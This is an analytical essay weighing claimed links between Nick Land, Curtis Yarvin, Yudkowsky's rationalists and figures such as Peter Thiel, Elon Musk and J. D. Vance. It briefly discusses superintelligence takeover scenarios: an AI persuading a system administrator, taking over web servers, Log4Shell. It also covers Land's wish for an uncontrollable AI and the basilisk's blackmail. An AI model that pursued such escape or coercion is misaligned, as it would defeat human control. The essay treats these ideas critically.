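Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998. In the mid-1990s he and Sadie Plant, who called herself a cyberfeminist, led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru), a group that mixed French philosophy with science fiction, jungle music and the horror stories of H. P. Lovecraft. Plant never filed the paperwork for it, and in 1997 a Warwick official told a journalist that the Ccru had officially never existed, although its name was on an office door.

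The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari argued that capitalism breaks up traditional societies and then tries to contain the forces it releases, and that the way to emancipation was to "accelerate the process". Land adopted the call for acceleration but not the goal of emancipation. In his essay "Machinic Desire" (1993), he described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to build itself out of human resources. On this view, people only seem to be using markets and machines for their own ends. The critic Benjamin Noys named this outlook accelerationism in 2010. Three years later, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek claimed the word for the left, arguing that capitalism now holds technology back and that an egalitarian politics could put it to better use. Land replied that the left was the obstacle to acceleration.

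By then Land had left Warwick, suffered a breakdown and resurfaced as a journalist in Shanghai, where he discovered Yarvin's blog. His 2012 series *The Dark Enlightenment* turned its sprawling posts into something like a system. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* summarizes his complaint as being that democracy constantly transfers resources from productive people to unproductive ones. Yarvin had a plan for orderly government, and Land added the hope that the end of democracy would release an uncontrollable digital superintelligence. Haider says much of the series also defends John Derbyshire, whom National Review had dropped over an essay about black people. Land worked from Yarvin's writing without knowing him personally, and the two first met in February 2026.

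Haider links Roko to Land through the word "hyperstition". Land coined it for things "equipoised between fiction and technology", meaning fictions that help make themselves real. Haider says the moral of the basilisk is a theory of cause and effect, and illustrates it with Anissimov's remark that the future is not "something that happens to us". He calls this theory hyperstition, and notes that Land and Anissimov both call themselves neoreactionaries.

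That last observation is evidence, as is Anissimov's former job at MIRI, but the rest is analogy. Anissimov's remark appeared in a book five years before Roko's post, and almost anyone who plans for the future would agree with it. Haider gives no sign that Land had read Roko, or that hyperstition led Land to Yarvin. He finds Land's admiration for Yarvin hard to comprehend and moves on with the words "Whatever the cause". In Verso's *On Nick Land*, McKenzie Wark warns against assuming that a writer's later positions "were always present in embryo". If Wark is right, even Land's early work is weak evidence about his later politics.

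The analogy is only partly sound. In both cases, a belief about the future changes what people do now and so helps bring that future about. But a hyperstition works through ordinary causes, as people act on a story that can be false when they first hear it. A bank run works the same way. Depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Roko's blackmail requires that the AI really would carry out its threat and that its victims can model it accurately. If people gave money because of a punishment that no machine would ever inflict, the basilisk would be a hyperstition, but Roko's argument would be wrong. People don't seem to have given money for this reason, either. *A few misconceptions* notes that critics never cite an example of anyone using the argument to raise money.

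The dates count against Haider's suggestion that "Dark Enlightenment" echoes Yudkowsky's "New Enlightenment". Yudkowsky's phrase comes from the Harper's article *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015), whose author interviewed him in July 2013. Land had published his title the year before. Yudkowsky may have used similar words earlier, or Haider may have meant only a general likeness. But both phrases have an obvious common source in the eighteenth-century Enlightenment, which Land was attacking and which Yudkowsky told Harper's he was continuing.

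### Opposite views of superintelligence

Land and Yudkowsky both expect that a superintelligence left to itself would not serve human purposes. Land welcomes this, but Yudkowsky has spent most of his career trying to prevent it. Haider's own essay puts people who work on AI safety among Land's enemies. It describes a 2017 conference on principles for safe AI as an assembly of the "Human Security System", Land's name for the defences that keep people from merging with technology.

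Land and Yudkowsky differ over the orthogonality thesis, a central premise of Yudkowsky's case, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips, so its designers have to give it good goals. Land attacked the thesis in a blog post, "Against Orthogonality". Its defenders accept that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself, gather resources and become more capable. Land went further and claimed that these are the only real goals. He argued that evolution has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a useful one, and that a mind devoted to improving itself will outcompete a mind that serves anything else. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, describes the step that an orthogonalist would resist as a "means-end-reversal", in which the pursuit of resources becomes an end in itself.

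Land's argument doesn't refute the thesis. A machine that wanted paperclips would also have reason to become smarter, so it need not fall behind. Even if self-improvers won every competition, other kinds of minds would still be possible, and winning wouldn't make the self-improvers' victory good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Yudkowsky as the model of someone who fundamentally mistrusts "bare intelligence", which Land trusts.

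Yudkowsky's views were once closer to Land's. According to Arc, he first hoped to build machines that would replace people or merge with them and spread through the galaxy. But he expected the machines to fill it with "fun and wonder", and he changed sides when he stopped believing that intelligence alone would lead to that.

Yarvin rejects the premise that the other two share. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, written around 2022, he states that "there is no AI risk". He thinks the cleverest people are already near the point where more intelligence stops helping much. In his view, a superintelligence could not talk a system administrator into helping it take over the world, because the administrator would ignore any message that seemed strange. Nor, he thinks, could it work out the length of the Emperor of China's nose as well as a doctor could measure it with calipers. According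 to a summary in *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?*, he has also argued that an AI would still depend on people because they control its electricity.

The argument about the nose shows that intelligence cannot replace missing information, but a machine that can act may be able to get it. Yarvin also doubted that a superintelligence would be much better at finding web servers it could take over with a simple request. But an attacker only needs to find a flaw before the defenders do, and a reader replied with the example of Log4Shell, which left millions of systems open to such attacks for years before anyone noticed.

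Yarvin closes by telling people who worry about AI to take up a better mission. He argues that government is the most powerful organisation in any society and that effective organisations have one person in command, so "the only effective altruism is monarchism". He sees the rationalists as possible recruits, but wants them to give up the belief that Haider uses to connect them with neoreaction.

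### Sandifer's case for a kinship

Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, the part-philosophy, part-horror book she was raising money for in 2016, makes a better case that Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land are alike, because it doesn't require them to want the same thing. She reads each as building a system from a few confident premises and following it past the point where ordinary moral feeling would have stopped him, until it produces something monstrous. For Yudkowsky, that is the basilisk. Roko derived it from Yudkowsky's own ideas, including his decision theory, his plan for a benevolent AI and his view that a copy of you is you. RationalWiki makes a similar point, that Yudkowsky and LessWrong reject the basilisk but advocate "almost all of the premises that add up to it".

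Sandifer admits that Yudkowsky differs from her other two subjects. Yarvin and Land accepted where their reasoning led, Yarvin to monarchy and Land to a future without people in charge, but Yudkowsky refused to. He wrote that if he had expected some design to torture people, "I would just build a different AI instead". Giving up a premise because it leads to a terrible conclusion is ordinary good reasoning, and Roko was asking him to do it. Sandifer's comparison explains why the basilisk frightened a few people who trusted the premises and could not find the mistake. It is weaker as a link to neoreaction, since many ambitious systems of ideas have produced conclusions that horrified their authors.

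## The claimed links to Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and the White House

Haider's article in Viewpoint Magazine cites several investments and meetings, which are easier to check than a likeness between ideas. Most involve Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and put the first outside money into Facebook. Haider makes five claims about Thiel, all of which are accurate: he wrote in an essay that freedom and democracy are incompatible; he was once the main backer of seasteading, the building of self-governing settlements at sea; he invested in Yarvin's software company; his company Palantir makes data-mining software for US intelligence agencies; and he took a role under Trump. Haider also suggests, without stating it, that Thiel shares Yarvin's politics, by introducing Thiel's essay as something Land cites "along with Yarvin".

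### What Thiel wrote in 2009

The line about freedom comes from *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), which Thiel wrote for Cato Unbound, the online journal of a libertarian think tank. He begins by opposing "confiscatory taxes, totalitarian collectives" and the belief that everyone has to die. By freedom he largely means economic freedom, and he objects to democracy because most voters don't want that kind of freedom. As a student at Stanford he had started a newspaper to change people's minds, but he later decided that it had mainly reached people who already agreed with it. The financial crisis of 2008 discouraged him further, because he blamed it on debt that government had encouraged, and the response was more debt and more government.

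Thiel argued that since 1920 the growth in welfare recipients and the extension of the vote to women, two groups "notoriously tough for libertarians", had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. This passage drew more anger than any other in the essay. In a later note he called it a commonplace observation about voting patterns and said that no class of people should lose the vote. He added that he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

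Thiel's answer was to leave politics behind, and he named three places to go: the internet, space and the sea. The internet was already available, but an escape into it might be imaginary. Space offered a real escape, but not before the second half of the century, and the sea lay somewhere between the two. Haider quotes Thiel's wish for "an escape from politics in all its forms" but omits the rest of the sentence, which lists what Thiel wants to escape, from "totalitarian and fundamentalist catastrophes" to the "unthinking demos" behind social democracy. The omission matters because Haider later uses Thiel as an example of totalitarianism, which the missing words reject. They don't show that Thiel supports democracy, though, since he lists an ordinary welfare state alongside tyranny.

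Land fairly read Thiel's essay as a case for exit, but Thiel doesn't propose a monarch or chief executive. Wanting to leave a country implies little about how to run the next one. For example, settlers on a platform in the Pacific could elect a mayor. Thiel and Yarvin agree on a narrower point, that arguing with the majority is a waste of time.

Thiel didn't follow his own advice. Chait (2016), in *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump*, contrasts Thiel's 2009 ideas about space colonies and private islands with his support for Trump in 2016, when he endorsed Trump in a speech at the Republican convention and gave more than a million dollars to help elect him. After the election, Thiel joined the executive committee of Trump's transition team.

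### The investments

Thiel gave $500,000 in 2008 to start the Seasteading Institute, led by Patri Friedman, a grandson of Milton Friedman. Patri Friedman wrote the lead essay in the issue of Cato Unbound that included Thiel's essay. He argued that libertarians overrate persuasion and that a working example of a freer society would do more, partly because existing governments would have to compete with it. Yarvin's Patchwork also relies on competition between governments. The two plans differ over who rules, a question Friedman left to the people who build each settlement.

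Yarvin began work on Urbit, a network of personal servers, in 2002. In 2013 he co-founded a company called Tlon to develop it, with seed money from Thiel, according to The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings*. The money came through Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. In 2011 Thiel had also given $100,000 to John Burnham, who became Tlon's other founder. The Information reports that a second large firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invested in Yarvin's work. That suggests investors saw a commercial case for Urbit. But early investors bet on founders as much as on products, and by 2013 Yarvin had been writing against democracy for six years, so his politics at least didn't put Thiel off.

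Haider's only comment on Palantir is that its software "hardly seems optimized to protect civil liberties" in the age of Trump's travel ban, and he gives no example of misuse. Palantir is still awkward for Thiel, because he wrote that he wanted to escape the state after co-founding a company that helps the state watch people. But this does not make him look like Yarvin.

### How close Thiel is to Yarvin

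The most quoted evidence came out about six months after Haider's essay, in the leaked emails that also showed how Breitbart wrote its guide to the alt-right. BuzzFeed News reports that shortly after the 2016 election, Yarvin told Milo Yiannopoulos he had been "coaching Thiel". Yiannopoulos said that Thiel certainly needed guidance on politics, and Yarvin replied, "Less than you might think!" Yarvin said he had watched the election at Thiel's house, and described Thiel as "fully enlightened, just plays it very carefully".

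Thiel declined to comment. The emails are Yarvin's account of himself, written to a far-right celebrity he had reason to impress. In the second, Yarvin writes that Thiel needs little guidance, which weakens his claim in the first to be coaching him. "Enlightened" may refer to the Dark Enlightenment, or it may only mean that Thiel had stopped believing what Yarvin thinks respectable people believe. The election night visit is more useful evidence, because it is a specific event that Thiel could have denied.

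Thiel has played the connection down. The Baffler, which had published an early article linking him to Yarvin, noted that he called its reporter a conspiracy theorist. In 2023 he told The Atlantic that he didn't think Yarvin's ideas would work, though he found him an "interesting and powerful" historian, a remark that The Preamble's *Peter Thiel Doesn't Believe in Democracy* also reports. Thiel had good reason to express doubt publicly whatever he believed, because an open monarchist would be an embarrassing political adviser. His statement and Yarvin's emails are both self-interested, but they are compatible. Thiel may like Yarvin and share his contempt for progressive institutions, yet reject neocameralism.

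Max Read, a journalist and newsletter writer, argues that most coverage gets the direction of influence between Yarvin and Thiel backwards. The Cato essay supports him, because in it Thiel dates his disillusionment to Stanford in the late 1980s and Manhattan in the 1990s, long before Yarvin had a blog. Yarvin later cited the essay in his own writing. On this reading, Yarvin supplied theory and jokes for a view Thiel already held. Alexander, who blames the press for a different reason, suggests in Astral Codex Ten that reporters took up neoreaction because it gave them something new to write after thousands of articles about Thiel.

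### The gifts to MIRI

Haider's essay discusses Thiel, Yudkowsky and MIRI without mentioning that Thiel paid for some of MIRI's work. MIRI lists $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation, which would rank fifth if MIRI's lists of recent and past donors were combined, just behind Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. This is the best-documented tie between Thiel and the people who worry about superintelligent AI, and it would have supported Haider's argument better than Breitbart's sentence about LessWrong.

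Nearly all of the Thiel Foundation's money must have reached MIRI before the spring of 2021. MIRI counts donors as recent if they gave at least $500 in the past five years, and in April 2026 it listed the foundation among its past contributors. Thiel was giving by 2006, when he offered $100,000 to match other people's donations to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. That was a year before Yarvin's manifesto and three years before LessWrong, so the first gifts can't have had anything to do with neoreaction on the forum.

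A shared donor is also weak evidence of shared politics. Thiel has backed Facebook, a payments company, settlements at sea and research on ageing, and the people who run them don't form a movement. MIRI's largest donor by far is Open Philanthropy, which has given $15.9 million, almost ten times Thiel's total. Open Philanthropy's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 Moskovitz pledged $20 million to help defeat Trump.

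Thiel has since turned on the people he once funded. In February 2024 he explained on Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen's interview series, why he is against rationalism. He also discussed the katechon, a figure in the New Testament that holds back the Antichrist, and the danger that a totalitarian world government poses to humanity, which he thinks others overlook. He expects people frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI to accept such a government for the sake of safety, and he thinks it might never end.

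Thiel applied this argument to particular people in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. According to recordings that reached the press, he named Yudkowsky, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made AI risk widely known, among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist". In Thiel's version, the Antichrist takes power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising to prevent it by stopping science.

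Thiel's charge has some basis. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on building superintelligence, backed by force if necessary, and Bostrom has considered whether humanity could survive some future technologies only with very intrusive policing and effective global governance. But governments have restricted nuclear weapons by treaty for half a century without forming a world state, so Thiel has to assume that limits on AI would go much further.

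Thiel's break with MIRI need not mean that he changed his mind. In 2006 Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build a superintelligence safely itself, but it now campaigns to stop anyone from building one. Thiel has long held that technological progress stalled around 1970 and that this stagnation is the great problem of the age. An institute that promised to end it would have appealed to him until it wanted to halt the fastest-moving technology. The quarrel badly weakens Haider's grouping, because by 2025 Thiel, his chief example of a Silicon Valley authoritarian, was denouncing the founder of LessWrong as a servant of tyranny.

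### Musk

Haider treats Elon Musk more cautiously. He concedes that "you won't hear him promoting NRx rhetoric" but says that Musk is committed to exit in his own way, pointing to his interest in Mars. He also notes that Yarvin told Vox he would choose Musk as America's chief executive and king. The claim about exit is an analogy, and the Vox remark is Yarvin's opinion of Musk. Musk did join a business advisory council under Trump, as did the heads of many large companies, and he resigned in June 2017 over Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement.

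The connection later grew closer, though not in the way Haider suggested. In early 2025 Musk led DOGE, an office that Trump set up to cut the federal workforce. Yarvin had been calling for something similar since 2012 under the acronym RAGE, for "Retire All Government Employees". Jamison and Dwoskin, in *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*, call Yarvin a powerful influence on the people who carried out the cuts, but report that he said he had never met Musk. Yarvin has told The New York Times that his ideas circulate mostly through staffers "who swim in this very online soup". The Bulwark, which quotes him, warns against exaggerating his importance and describes him as a conduit for other people's ideas. Conservatives had wanted to shrink the civil service for decades, so officials could have wanted the cuts without reading Yarvin.

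By July 2025, Musk had consulted Yarvin about starting a third party, two people briefed on the conversation told reporters (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Elon Musk consulted Curtis Yarvin, right-wing thinker, on third party*, 2025). Yarvin thinks elections should end and, according to the article, has no expertise in starting parties.

### Bannon, Vance and the White House

Politico reported in February 2017 that Yarvin was communicating through an intermediary with Steve Bannon, by then Trump's chief strategist. Yarvin told Vox the same day that the idea was "preposterous" and that he had never communicated with Bannon "directly or indirectly". When The Atlantic asked a few days later who the intermediary was, he named a Twitter user who called himself a "Nationalist, Fascist, Nudist Bodybuilder!" Haider reports all this fairly. He says the claim remained unverified and that it is hard to tell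 whether Yarvin was hiding something or trolling.

The leaked emails make the word "indirectly" harder to accept. On March 27, 2016, Yiannopoulos's team sent the Breitbart guide to Bannon for approval and, on a separate chain, to Yarvin for comment. Bannon had therefore reviewed an article that Yarvin helped to shape, almost a year before Yarvin's denial. Bannon replied that he appreciated "any piece that mentions evola", which supports Haider's report that he probably read Julius Evola, the Italian fascist philosopher. The exchange doesn't confirm a channel to the White House, because it took place before Bannon joined Trump's campaign and Yarvin may not have known who else was reading the draft. If there was a channel, it can't have lasted long, since Bannon left the White House in August 2017.

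A better-documented link is J. D. Vance, who was known only as the author of a memoir when Haider was writing. Thiel spent about $15 million on Vance's successful Senate campaign in 2022. Zeteo quotes Thiel's biographer Max Chafkin, who called Vance and another candidate "extensions" of Thiel. In 2021 Vance cited Yarvin on a podcast and said that Trump, if he returned to office, should fire every mid-level bureaucrat and replace them with "our people". That is recognizably Yarvin's proposal, though The Independent notes that Vance also found Yarvin's outlook "too pessimistic".

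Vance and Yarvin don't appear to be close. In July 2024 Yarvin wrote that he had "barely even met" Vance, and called him a "random normie politician". He later told Politico, in an interview quoted in The Nerd Reich's *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'*, that they had met once since the election, at a party, where Vance greeted him as a "reactionary fascist". Yarvin took it as neither quite an insult nor quite a compliment. Vance did borrow one of Yarvin's ideas about personnel, which is a stronger link to the White House than Haider could show in 2017, but a much weaker one than having a monarchist there.

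### "Openly totalitarian"

Haider's broadest claim is that the whole community behind the machines, including Thiel and Yarvin, has an "openly totalitarian" tendency. He then cites the 2016 shift toward Republicans in donations from Silicon Valley's political action committees. A company's committee gives mostly to politicians who can help or hurt the company, and Republicans controlled both houses of Congress that year, so the shift could have happened without anyone in Silicon Valley changing their political views.

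Individual donations are a better guide, and in 2016 they favored Hillary Clinton. Employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, were among her largest sources of campaign money. Moskovitz's $20 million was about 16 times the $1.25 million that Thiel gave to help Trump. Thiel knew that he was unusual. He told the Hoover Institution that it had been "perfectly acceptable" for him to support the libertarian Ron Paul in 2008 and 2012, and "much more dangerous to support Donald Trump".

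By 2024 some of the owners had turned toward Trump. Musk spent more than $250 million to elect him, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed him. Thiel, who had said he would sit the election out, gave Trump's campaign nothing. The Nation (2025) reports that Thiel thinks executives left Obama's party for Trump as they came to accept Thiel's view that progress had stalled. Others have pointed to taxes and to the Biden administration's regulation of cryptocurrency and AI. The employees didn't follow the owners, and Alphabet's staff were again among the largest sources of money for the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris.

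Haider was therefore wrong about the people who build the machines but more accurate about some of the people who own them. Owners can matter more, since they decide what a company makes and whom it sells to. But donating to a Republican is far from totalitarianism, which usually means a state trying to control every part of life, including private belief. Even Yarvin's ideal state doesn't fit that definition well, since he wants to abolish politics but otherwise leave people alone. "Authoritarian" would be accurate for Yarvin and arguable for Thiel.

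"Openly" is hard to defend too. Wired says that Thiel differs from his peers mainly because he is willing to act on such views in public, while the others may only worry in private that democracy chooses leaders badly. Jacobin's *Peter Thiel, Would-Be Philosopher King, Takes on Democracy* (2025) makes nearly the same accusation as Haider did eight years earlier, but it describes Thiel's program as "authoritarian control disguised as innovation", which is hard to reconcile with "openly". If Yarvin was telling Yiannopoulos the truth about how careful Thiel is, "disguised" is the more accurate word.
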